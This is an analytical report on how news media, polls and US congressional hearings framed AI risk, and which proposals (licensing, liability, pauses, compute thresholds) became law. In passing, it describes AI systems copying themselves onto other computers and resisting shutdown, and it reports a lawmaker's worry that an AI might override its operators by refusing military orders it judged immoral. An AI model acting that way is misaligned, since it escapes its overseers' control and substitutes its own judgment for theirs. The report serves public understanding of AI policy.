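Most people who hear about an open letter or declaration on AI hear about it from the news. If newspapers mostly printed one of the two warnings, humanist or technical, that might help explain which laws followed. Several research teams have counted the dangers that newspapers describe, but their counts depend on the categories they used, and no team had a category that matches the humanist framing.

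### Thirty years of The New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined New York Times coverage of AI from January 1986 to mid-2016. Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million articles for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found over 8,000. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked which hopes and concerns from a fixed list it expressed.

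Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Coverage rose steeply from late 2009, and the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI grew to more than three times its 1980s level. That increase is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz also counted a concern if just one of the three workers labelling a paragraph marked it. In a check of paragraphs about military uses, about a fifth of these marks were wrong, but requiring two workers to agree would have missed 41 percent of the real cases. Random errors of this kind would make a trend harder to see but wouldn't create one, so the rise is probably real, though the threefold figure is only approximate.

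The study listed seven concerns: loss of control, lost jobs, military uses, machines without ethics, slow progress, a "singularity" that harms humanity, and a harmful merging of people with machines. An article about Weizenbaum's fear of computer psychotherapists would have counted as pessimistic but matched none of these, except perhaps lost jobs. The study shows that the technical framing became more common, but it can't show what happened to the humanist one.

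The series also ends when alarm about killer robots was near its height. *Contending Frames*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tracked four frames in the news and found that "Killer Robots" peaked in 2015 as a share of AI articles. It was then almost as common as the international competition frame, but it later became the rarest of the four.

### Seven kinds of risk in six countries

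Later researchers replaced the paid workers with language models. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles published from January 2022 to October 2024 in the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They could download only 31,252 articles, fewer than a fifth of those they had found, because paywalls and dead links blocked the rest. GPT-4o identified the articles that described effects of AI and summarised the harmful effects. Of the downloaded articles, 12,385 (about 40 percent) described at least one harm.

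The model sorted each harm into one of seven domains from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks. It scored 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy when tested on 300 harms the researchers had labelled by hand. The shares below combine all six countries and add up to more than 100 percent because an article can describe several risks.

| Domain | Share of articles | Examples of what it includes |
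|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36% | Lost jobs, concentrated power, less respect for human creativity |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33% | Cyberattacks, weapons, propaganda, scams |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | Unequal treatment, abusive content |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 19% | AI pursuing its own goals, unreliable systems, opaque decisions |
| Misinformation | 19% | False claims, loss of a shared reality |
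| Privacy and security | 15% | Leaked personal data, hacked AI systems |
| Human-computer interaction | 9% | Emotional dependence, loss of human agency |

Harari's argument would be split across at least four of these rows. Fake intimacy belongs under human-computer interaction, the curtain of illusions under misinformation, political bots under misuse, and machine-made culture under socioeconomic risks, along with redundancies and the electricity use of data centres. The study reports results only for whole domains, so readers can't work out how much coverage his argument received overall. The 9 percent for human-computer interaction is also the least reliable figure, because the model was worst at recognising that domain.

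The technical framing has its own row, but that row counts a self-driving car that misreads a junction alongside a system that deceives its developers, so the 19 percent probably overstates how often newspapers printed the technical warning. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same three researchers, is more useful here. It covers 27 countries and uses categories they built from the coverage itself. Existential risks made up about 3.5 percent of the 47,731 harms they found, compared with 31 percent for societal risks. "Cognitive risks", which may include some humanist worries about judgement and dependence, were also a larger category than existential risks.

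In the United States, the mix of risks covered varied with an outlet's politics. Misuse appeared in 43 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36 percent of those from left-leaning ones. Discrimination appeared in 36 percent and 25 percent, respectively. The two sides often meant different things by the same risk. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founders as people of colour and that chatbots favoured leftists, while left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour.

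Examples from right-leaning outlets include both the technical and the humanist warning. In the system safety category, these outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about ChatGPT's weak guardrails. Under human-computer interaction, right-leaning outlets described loneliness and the loss of genuine human connection, while left-leaning ones described doctors who accept an AI system's output without checking it. Allaham and colleagues offer these examples as illustrations and don't count how often each kind appears, and right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6 percent of the American articles. Still, the pattern makes it less surprising that conservatives such as Bannon endorsed a declaration containing both warnings.

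### Looking for frames without a checklist

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) tried not to decide in advance what to look for. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million tweets from verified Twitter accounts. Their software placed words used in similar ways close together in a mathematical space, then searched for groups of related words. The researchers read typical examples and named each group. They called one group from the news "X-risk Campaigns"; its nearest words included "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons".

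Cultural warnings were spread across several groupings here too. "Misinformation" and "Mental Health" appear among the issues AI raises for society. "Companionship", which mostly concerns elderly people, appears among the uses of AI, and "Humanlikeness", whose nearest words include "lifelike" and "boyfriend", appears among the ways AI changes over time. The researchers chose these groupings themselves, so they did use a checklist, though a much looser one. Their software also read only the text within two sentences of a term such as "chatbot", an average of about 84 words per article. It would miss much of the argument in an essay like Harari's, which explains money and religion before it discusses machines.

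The team also held 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Three disagreements kept coming up: whether people design AI from the top down or let it emerge from data, whether a system is a tool or something closer to a coworker, and whether to slow development down or speed it up. The view of AI as something like a coworker is close to Harari's claim that AI is an agent. But people who favoured caution also talked about racial bias, energy use and the power of large technology companies, so the interviews don't divide neatly into humanist and technical camps.

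The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and three colleagues proposed a simpler scheme in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024) lists their four narratives about generative AI:

- AI may escape human control and cause a catastrophe.
- Developers should accelerate, because the benefits far outweigh small risks.
- Present harms such as deepfakes and unequal access deserve priority over speculative ones.
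- Governments should deal with present and existential risks together.

They also found that 46 percent of news articles on generative AI were negative and that positive coverage had declined. Those figures measure tone, not how much coverage each narrative received. Harari would be hard to place in this scheme because his worry about chatbots already in use suggests the third narrative, while his worry about AI taking control suggests the first. Taken alone, his London remarks, in which he welcomed AI in medicine but rejected superintelligence, might suggest the fourth.

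### The distraction argument

Gilardi's third narrative often comes with the accusation that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. The best-known statement of this accusation came three days after the pause letter of March 2023, from four of the people who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", an AI-ethics paper the letter cited. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". It said the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

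The four authors also argue in the statement that talk of "powerful digital minds" may lead readers to imagine somebody behind the text, trust it too much, and blame the machine instead of the company that built it. Dennett feared much the same mistake, though the four come from AI-ethics research and proposed that companies document their training data and answer for what their products do. They exaggerated when they said that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since it did mention machine-made propaganda. They agreed with its call for watermarks.

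Others soon repeated the accusation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that superintelligence is easy to talk about because Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tell wonderful stories, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

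Newspapers don't seem to have given much space to extinction. Besides the 3.5 percent figure from 27 countries, there is *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading US dailies, which found a cautious tone and more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage focused on economics. That is a problem for both humanist and technical critics. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* did find dramatic comparisons, and describes likening AI to nuclear weapons or climate change as a common theme in three newspapers. Still, if present harms got too little space, enthusiasm about business is a more likely cause than fear of extinction.

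### Three experiments with headlines

Readers might lose interest in present harms even if newspapers give extinction little space, because a frightening story can make other problems look minor. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

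In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks, another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in the second experiment they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how large its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

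The existential headlines worked as expected. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument predicts that they should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. This table shows the change compared with people who read nothing:

| Rating of immediate harms | First | Second | Third |
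|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of the changes run counter to the argument, though only the increase of 0.18 is statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment fits the argument but just missed significance (a corrected p-value of 0.051, where 0.05 is the usual limit). The larger third experiment didn't reproduce that drop, but it had no British participants, so the two countries may still differ.

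In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them, than existential ones. The fear that a few alarming headlines would make readers forget bias or lost jobs looks mistaken. But participants saw the headlines only once. They could also rate every harm as worrying, whereas parliaments and research funders have to choose which bills and grants to spend their limited time on. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said that talking about long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones, a more careful claim than the paper's title. Gebru and her co-authors objected mainly to the priorities of powerful people, whom this experiment didn't study.

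The study didn't test the humanist framing either. The immediate harms it described included bias, misinformation and job losses, which combine concerns from AI-ethics research, humanist writing and economics. No group read only about machines that befriend people or take over their stories. Researchers still don't know whether Harari's warnings make readers more or less worried about bias or extinction.

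### Messages that move people

Readers may believe a warning without acting on it, so campaigners want to know which warnings prompt action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, tested messages on 1,063 people. According to the Centre for Future Generations, messages about jobs and children had the highest potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group.

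Trippenbach and colleagues give psychological reasons for this. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and see no connection between a story about extinction and their own lives. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, adds that a story in which everyone dies has nobody to rescue. One professional interviewed by Anthis and colleagues described their reaction to hearing a word like "catastrophic": "I switch off completely".

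The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Seismic as a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. Such a group might have preferred to find that existential risk persuades people, which makes the result more credible, but it also has an interest in showing that the field needs better marketing. The result only partly supports the humanist framing. Children and relationships are among that framing's main subjects, but jobs belong to an older worry about machines and wages, which Wiener had in 1949. The paper also recommends everyday concerns partly so that people who mobilise around them will create political demand for "structural measures", which could include rules that a safety researcher wants for different reasons.

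*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result. After a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50 to 70 percent, and 96 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew least about AI risk changed their estimates most. This audience had chosen to attend a talk about existential risk and began with a median of 50 percent, so its responses are weak evidence about the general public. The two studies also measured different things, and a long conversation may well convince people of a danger even if a short message would never get them to campaign about it.

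### The poll on the Declaration

The Future of Life Institute also published *New Poll* (2026), which reports an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters on the principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The survey ran on 19 and 20 February 2026 and had a margin of error of 4.7 points. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements and then said whether they agreed with individual principles.

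In the main pair of statements, as the institute summarises it, Statement A described AI that serves people without replacing them. Under it, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies answer for harms. In Statement B, progress moves fast, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Eighty percent chose A and 10 percent chose B. Eighty-nine percent of Harris voters and 73 percent of Trump voters chose A.

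Statement A contains at least half a dozen proposals, and someone who cared about only one of them would still choose it. As summarized here, it also omits drawbacks that opponents of regulation would certainly bring up, such as slower medical research, higher prices and competition with China. In another pair, respondents chose between a statement that AI should not replace meaningful relationships and that children deserve extra protection, and a statement that AI may serve as tutors, coaches or companions if users want. They preferred the first by 73 percent to 15, but neither suited a respondent who wanted limits for children and freedom for adults.

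The questions about single principles are more informative, and they cover both framings:

| Principle | Agree |
|---|---|
| Operators can promptly shut down powerful AI | 83% |
| AI identifies itself as artificial | 78% |
| Companies label content that people could mistake for human work | 77% |
| No AI that self-replicates, improves itself autonomously, resists shutdown or controls weapons of mass destruction | 76% |
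| AI does not supplant foundational relationships | 72% |
| No superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety, with strong public support | 69% |

Voters apparently like nearly everything in the Declaration, and the differences in support are too small to suggest they prefer one framing. People also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when nobody asks them to give anything up. The poll is fair evidence that these principles wouldn't offend most voters, but much weaker evidence that voters would reward a politician for enacting them, which is closer to what Trippenbach and colleagues were trying to find out.

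### From public attention to a law

If articles about loss of control doubled in the year before a legislature passed a law on it, that would not prove that the articles influenced the law. A new chatbot might have alarmed both reporters and legislators, or the bill itself might have prompted the articles. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that narratives about AI risk constrain what governments decide, but it bases its analysis on sample statements from three groups in the debate. Such statements can show what a group wants governments to do, but not whether any government did it because of them.

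Low coverage doesn't rule out influence either. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that this created a pipeline of people into AI companies, think tanks and the federal government. A staff member from that pipeline could put a clause into a bill even if newspapers gave the risk little coverage and the public ranked extinction low. Safety groups turned to video creators only recently. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, attributed the change to a "massive awareness gap with the public".

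Public support also can't explain why legislators enact one proposal and drop another when majorities support almost all of them. Sixty-nine percent of the voters in the February poll wanted to prohibit superintelligence for now, yet the Sanders and Casar bill still looked unlikely to pass in September. The institute also described its poll as a mandate for policymakers, so a senator who quotes the 69 percent may have learned the figure from a lobbyist. That would be evidence that the institute reached the senator, but not that voters had pressured either of them.

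A warning can also influence people in ways its author never wanted. Anthis and colleagues point out that "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" easily becomes "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. Their example is Sam Altman, who said that Yudkowsky, one of the most persistent advocates of slowing AI, had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

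## Who testified to Congress and what lawmakers took up

Transcripts of congressional hearings are better evidence of influence than press coverage or polls, because they show who proposed an idea and which legislator repeated it. A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee produced the fullest record on AI in six "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican.

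*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages of roughly three lines by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses kept raising and senators adopted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead for the sake of American values. People outside the industry sometimes expressed these ideas too. Stuart Russell, for instance, valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

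| Hearing | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Rules for AI | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (psychologist) |
| Principles for regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (computer scientists) |
| Legislating on AI | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (law professor) |
| The future of journalism | Heads of two media trade associations and Condé Nast, Jeff Jarvis (journalism professor) |
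| Election deepfakes | New Hampshire's secretary of state, three technology chief executives |
| Insiders' perspectives | Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders, David Evan Harris |

Leach exaggerates in saying that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. The text refers to ten industry representatives among 16 participants, but the appendix names 21 people and lists eight of them purely as industry. Marcus and Bengio, whom Leach counts as both academics and industry, bring the number to ten, just under half. Including Toner, Mitchell and Saunders, who also had past or present ties to the industry, brings it to 13 of 21.

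The appendix lists no historian or philosopher, but it covers only this series of six hearings. The philosopher Shannon Vallor testified to a different Senate committee in November 2023. Two of the six hearings dealt with humanist subjects (journalism and faked election material), but the senators heard about them mostly from publishers, broadcasters and technology firms.

Leach writes as a critic of the industry, endorses the linguist Emily Bender's description of AI as "a marketing term", and set out to find ways of talking about AI that serve companies. The three ideas appear in the transcripts, but Leach selects examples without counting how often each idea came up, and has no theme for danger, which the witnesses discussed at length. Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power, although both came to support requiring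 companies to get a licence.

### A licence, a lawsuit and a pause

At the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, Altman suggested in his opening statement that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability, according to the official transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared this to the licence required to build a nuclear power plant, and Altman agreed that an agency should be able to take an AI licence away. When another senator asked each witness for two or three reforms, Altman listed the agency first, followed by safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent audits. The law firm Pillsbury counted four senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing.

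In May, Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientists, and Hawley expected the companies to capture it. By July Blumenthal had decided that some kind of agency was necessary, and later that summer he and Hawley proposed one. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* describes their plan, under which developers of advanced models would register with a federal agency that could audit the models and issue licences.

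This proposal can be traced fairly clearly to a witness, but Altman didn't introduce the senators to the idea of an agency. Peter Welch of Vermont had sponsored a bill for a digital regulator the year before. Altman's support may have mattered more because it removed an obstacle. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

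Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked how a law should define the models that need a licence. Altman thought a threshold based on computation would be easiest, but he preferred a list of capabilities. He gave two examples offhand, the ability to help create new biological agents and the ability to persuade or manipulate people or influence their behaviour or beliefs. The second would have made the humanists' main worry a criterion for licensing, the remedy technical researchers favoured. It would have been hard to apply, since ordinary chatbots can change people's opinions in a few minutes.

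Hawley himself preferred lawsuits. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked Altman. He and Blumenthal soon introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, named after the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. At the July hearing Blumenthal said they had based the bill on feedback from witnesses, which seems to give the witnesses too much credit. In May, at least, the witnesses had mostly agreed with senators. Durbin and Graham raised Section 230 themselves, Altman answered that he didn't yet know the right approach to liability, and Marcus warned that litigation could take a decade. Blumenthal also mentioned that he had called for abolishing Section 230 about 15 years earlier.

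The six-month pause was the clearest example of a proposal that the senators dropped. Hawley asked the witnesses whether they supported it, two months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter had requested it. Marcus had signed the letter, but said he took it "spiritually, not literally" and would rather delay the release of untested systems to 100 million people. Altman thought safety standards mattered more than a pause of fixed length, and Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Hawley, a critic of the companies, asked whether a pause wouldn't help people develop safety standards, but got no real answer. Blumenthal then said that foreign adversaries would not wait. Booker said that nobody was pausing, and Marcus agreed.

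Leach treats exchanges like this as evidence that a belief in inevitability closed off debate, and that seems right here. Booker argued partly that no body existed to enforce a pause, a strange objection given that he had just spent the morning discussing a new agency. But not all the witnesses accepted that AI was inevitable. Leach quotes Booker's earlier remark that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, but omits Marcus's reply that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", such as self-improving machines.

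### Safety researchers on elections

In May Blumenthal had quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman hadn't said what was. Altman then said only that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

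Ten weeks later, Blumenthal brought up human extinction without prompting. His opening remarks on 25 July, printed in a second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), also mention self-replicating machines and a system that resists being turned off. He had read the witnesses' written testimony, and the one-sentence statement on extinction had appeared between the two hearings. Either could explain his new vocabulary. He also said that when he talked with people about AI, the image of it out of control held their attention. This is consistent with the message tests in which extinction ranked last, because fear may not lead voters to act.

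The three witnesses then described different dangers:

- Amodei concentrated on biological weapons. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI tools could supply, unreliably, some of the production steps missing from textbooks. He saw a substantial risk that systems would be able to supply all of them within two or three years, and wanted every new model to pass safety tests before release.
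- Bengio had come to think that human-level AI might be only a few years away. He asked for licences, much more safety research, and secure laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI.
- Russell compared the problem of control to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He proposed a right to know whether one is talking to a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves.

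Blumenthal first asked Russell, Amodei and Bengio about the 2024 election, so they discussed propaganda, although they had come to talk about weapons and loss of control. Russell explained that someone could give a system everything a person had published, have it write disinformation tailored to that person, and do the same for a million people "before lunch". Amodei wanted a law requiring labels on AI-generated content. Bengio worried that people could cheaply retrain a publicly available model to behave like an internet troll. Technical researchers made a large part of the humanist case in these hearings because a senator asked about the election.

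The licence that Bengio wanted became part of the Blumenthal and Hawley plan, though Blumenthal had already put licensing on his own list that afternoon. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed federal oversight of the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Their concern closely resembled Amodei's concern with weapons, but none of the four attended the July hearing. Anthropic had also briefed government officials privately, so the idea could have reached the senators through conversations with no transcript.

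Bengio also suggested that social media companies should give accounts only to people who had identified themselves, ideally in person. Unlike Dennett's watermarks, which would mark counterfeit people, this would mark real ones. Blumenthal thanked him and turned to Hawley, who asked Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned. The licensing plan that followed covered AI models but not social media accounts.

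### The Senate forums and the road map

Senators also learned about AI outside the subcommittee. Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, notes that its third hearing was a day before the first AI Insight Forum, part of a series that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised to brief senators. Dozens of technology executives, civil society groups and experts took part in the forums over several months.

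The forum of 6 December 2023 was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", so at least one term from safety research, "alignment", had reached the Senate's agenda. Its participants included sceptics such as Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023) objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which an investor had popularised that spring, arguing that such religious language polarises debate. Omaar also compared fears of AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

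The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists could point out that cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying anything, and there is no such natural experiment for superintelligence. Still, Omaar did not dismiss the risk, and proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would define human-level AI, test for it, and alert the world if anyone built it. That might be useful, but if Good was right about an intelligence explosion, the alert could come too late.

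Schumer's group published its road map for legislation in May 2024 and left legislation to the ordinary committees. Roll Call found that the road map and its accompanying material mentioned existential risk once, in a note that some participants in one briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm and others were more optimistic. A single noncommittal sentence after months of briefings, including one with "doomsday" in its title, suggests that the senators either were not persuaded or could not agree. Counting mentions is a crude measure, however, since a document can deal with dangerous models without using the word "existential".

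Roll Call gives disagreement within the industry as one reason. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the statement on extinction, while Montgomery told one of Schumer's briefings that AI was not an existential risk and that the country did not need licences. IBM wanted the courts to hold developers and users liable instead, a position surprisingly close to Hawley's. When asked whether his own proposal would pass that year, Romney said Congress moves "as slow as molasses".

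One narrower idea advanced a little. Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs, two California Democrats, got a provision into the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill that required a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Russell had asked for something similar, but Lieu has a degree in computer science and had signed the extinction statement, so he may not have got the idea from Russell's testimony.

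By May 2025, many legislators were more worried about regulating too much than too little. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2025) describes a House hearing at which Republicans attacked the European Union's AI law and stressed staying ahead of China. Two years earlier, Blumenthal had cited Europe's progress to criticize Congress.

### Scholars, artists and parents

Humanist worries were prominent in the hearings from the start. Near the end of the May 2023 session, Hawley read out a list of harms he had been keeping. It included lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to free elections, but not loss of control or extinction.

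Scholars deserve only a small part of the credit for what lawmakers took up. Dennett sent Marcus the manuscript of his essay on counterfeit people the night before the hearing, and Marcus used the phrase twice in front of the senators. But Marcus applied the idea mainly to crime and market manipulation, and did not mention that Dennett wanted to outlaw making counterfeit people. Blumenthal moved on to his own three principles, and no senator repeated the phrase. Hawley, without prompting, quoted a humanist thinker, the psychologist Carl Jung, on technology advancing faster than morality.

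Dennett and Harari both proposed making machines identify themselves, but even this idea reached the senators through other people. Montgomery called for it in her opening statement, before Marcus had spoken. Altman supported it when Hawley asked about elections, and Russell made it the first item on his list in July. Montgomery's reasons were commercial. IBM sells AI to other businesses, and she described trust as its "license to operate".

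Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee who had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks, spoke up for artists. She pressed Altman to promise that OpenAI would not train its models on musicians' work or use their voices without consent, and asked how it would pay them. He said creators deserved control and should benefit, but didn't make the promise. Blackburn's questions were more about property than culture. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota came closer to the humanist argument when she asked who would report on high school football and city council scandals if local newspapers closed, though her remedy was also payment. None of the 21 witnesses in the series was a musician or a member of the clergy.

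Parents influenced the hearings before any of them testified about chatbots. Senators of both parties said Congress had failed to regulate social media and must not repeat the mistake. The committee had unanimously approved four bills on child abuse online the week before. Graham described a mother who complains three times that an app is being used to bully her child, gets no reply, and cannot sue after the child's suicide. Ossoff warned Altman that the subcommittee would look "very harshly" on technology that harms children.

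In September 2025 a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Hawley heard from Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, each of whom had a teenage son who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The following month Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors. The cases fit the humanist framing well, since the chatbots had talked like friends and the boys had confided in them. But a senator who had worked for years on children's online safety could act on the parents' testimony without a theory of language.

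Congress could have heard from other victims. In March 2023 Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a witness from the AI-ethics tradition, urged a House subcommittee to listen to people misidentified by facial recognition or denied credit and jobs by biased software. Blumenthal later entered a report by the center into the record of his May hearing, where it fills more than 1,200 pages, but no senator mentioned it aloud. Mitchell, the only witness in the series whom Leach lists as an AI-ethics researcher, didn't testify until the sixth hearing, on 17 September 2024 (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*).

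### Alarm without hearings

By 2026 members of Congress were worried about many different aspects of AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Dave Min, reproduces a press account of a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on 16 April. Members asked about pornographic fakes, government data in chatbots, and AI's energy use. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands". Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank that employed Omaar, answered that he didn't think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

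John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. A safety researcher would recognise this as a machine overriding its operators, but some humanist critics might object more to a machine that never refused. Listeners could see such a refusal as a loss of control or as a welcome check on the use of force, depending on whether they trusted the people giving the orders.

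That September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, collected complaints that Congress was ignoring such warnings. Eric Michael Garcia, a journalist at The Independent, wrote that there had been "almost zero hearings" on what AI meant for national security, privacy and employment. Paul Williams, who runs the Center for Public Enterprise, found that the Senate committee responsible for technology had scheduled no such hearings for the next four months and was prioritizing a bill on college sports.

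"Almost zero" leaves out the earlier hearings, but 2026 did differ from 2023. In 2023, Blumenthal's subcommittee held its first three hearings in four months, when the best-known warnings were a few months old. In 2026 the warnings were blunter and came from people inside the companies, but the approaching midterm elections left less time for hearings. Casar, who called the situation an emergency, wanted hearings on the superintelligence ban that he and Sanders had announced the week before. They had written the bill before Congress heard any testimony on it.

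## Laws on catastrophic risk and loss of control

The Sanders and Casar bill is one of several attempts since 2023 to turn the technical framing into law. Governments have mostly accepted the framing's account of the danger but not its strongest remedies. The laws now in force require companies to test their largest models, explain how they manage catastrophic risks, or report serious incidents. Proposals to require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model have not passed.

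| Measure | Training computation, in operations | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Above 10^26 | Report training and safety tests to the government | Ended January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | Above 10^26, at a cost over $100 million | Keep a shutdown capability; don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Governor's veto, September 2024 |
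| AI Act, Articles 51 to 55 (EU) | Above 10^25 | Test for systemic risks, reduce them, report incidents | In force; enforcement since August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Above 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Above 10^26 | Similar to SB 53, with faster reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Above 10^26 | Federal testing before release | Before a Senate committee |
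| Sanders and Casar bill (US) | 10^25 or more, for the pause | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI | Before Congress |

### How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for high-risk ones such as hiring and credit, and required providers to make sure people knew when they were talking to a chatbot. This suited AI-ethics researchers, who mostly study particular uses. But the draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, even though the same model may be used to screen job applicants, help with schoolwork and hack computers.

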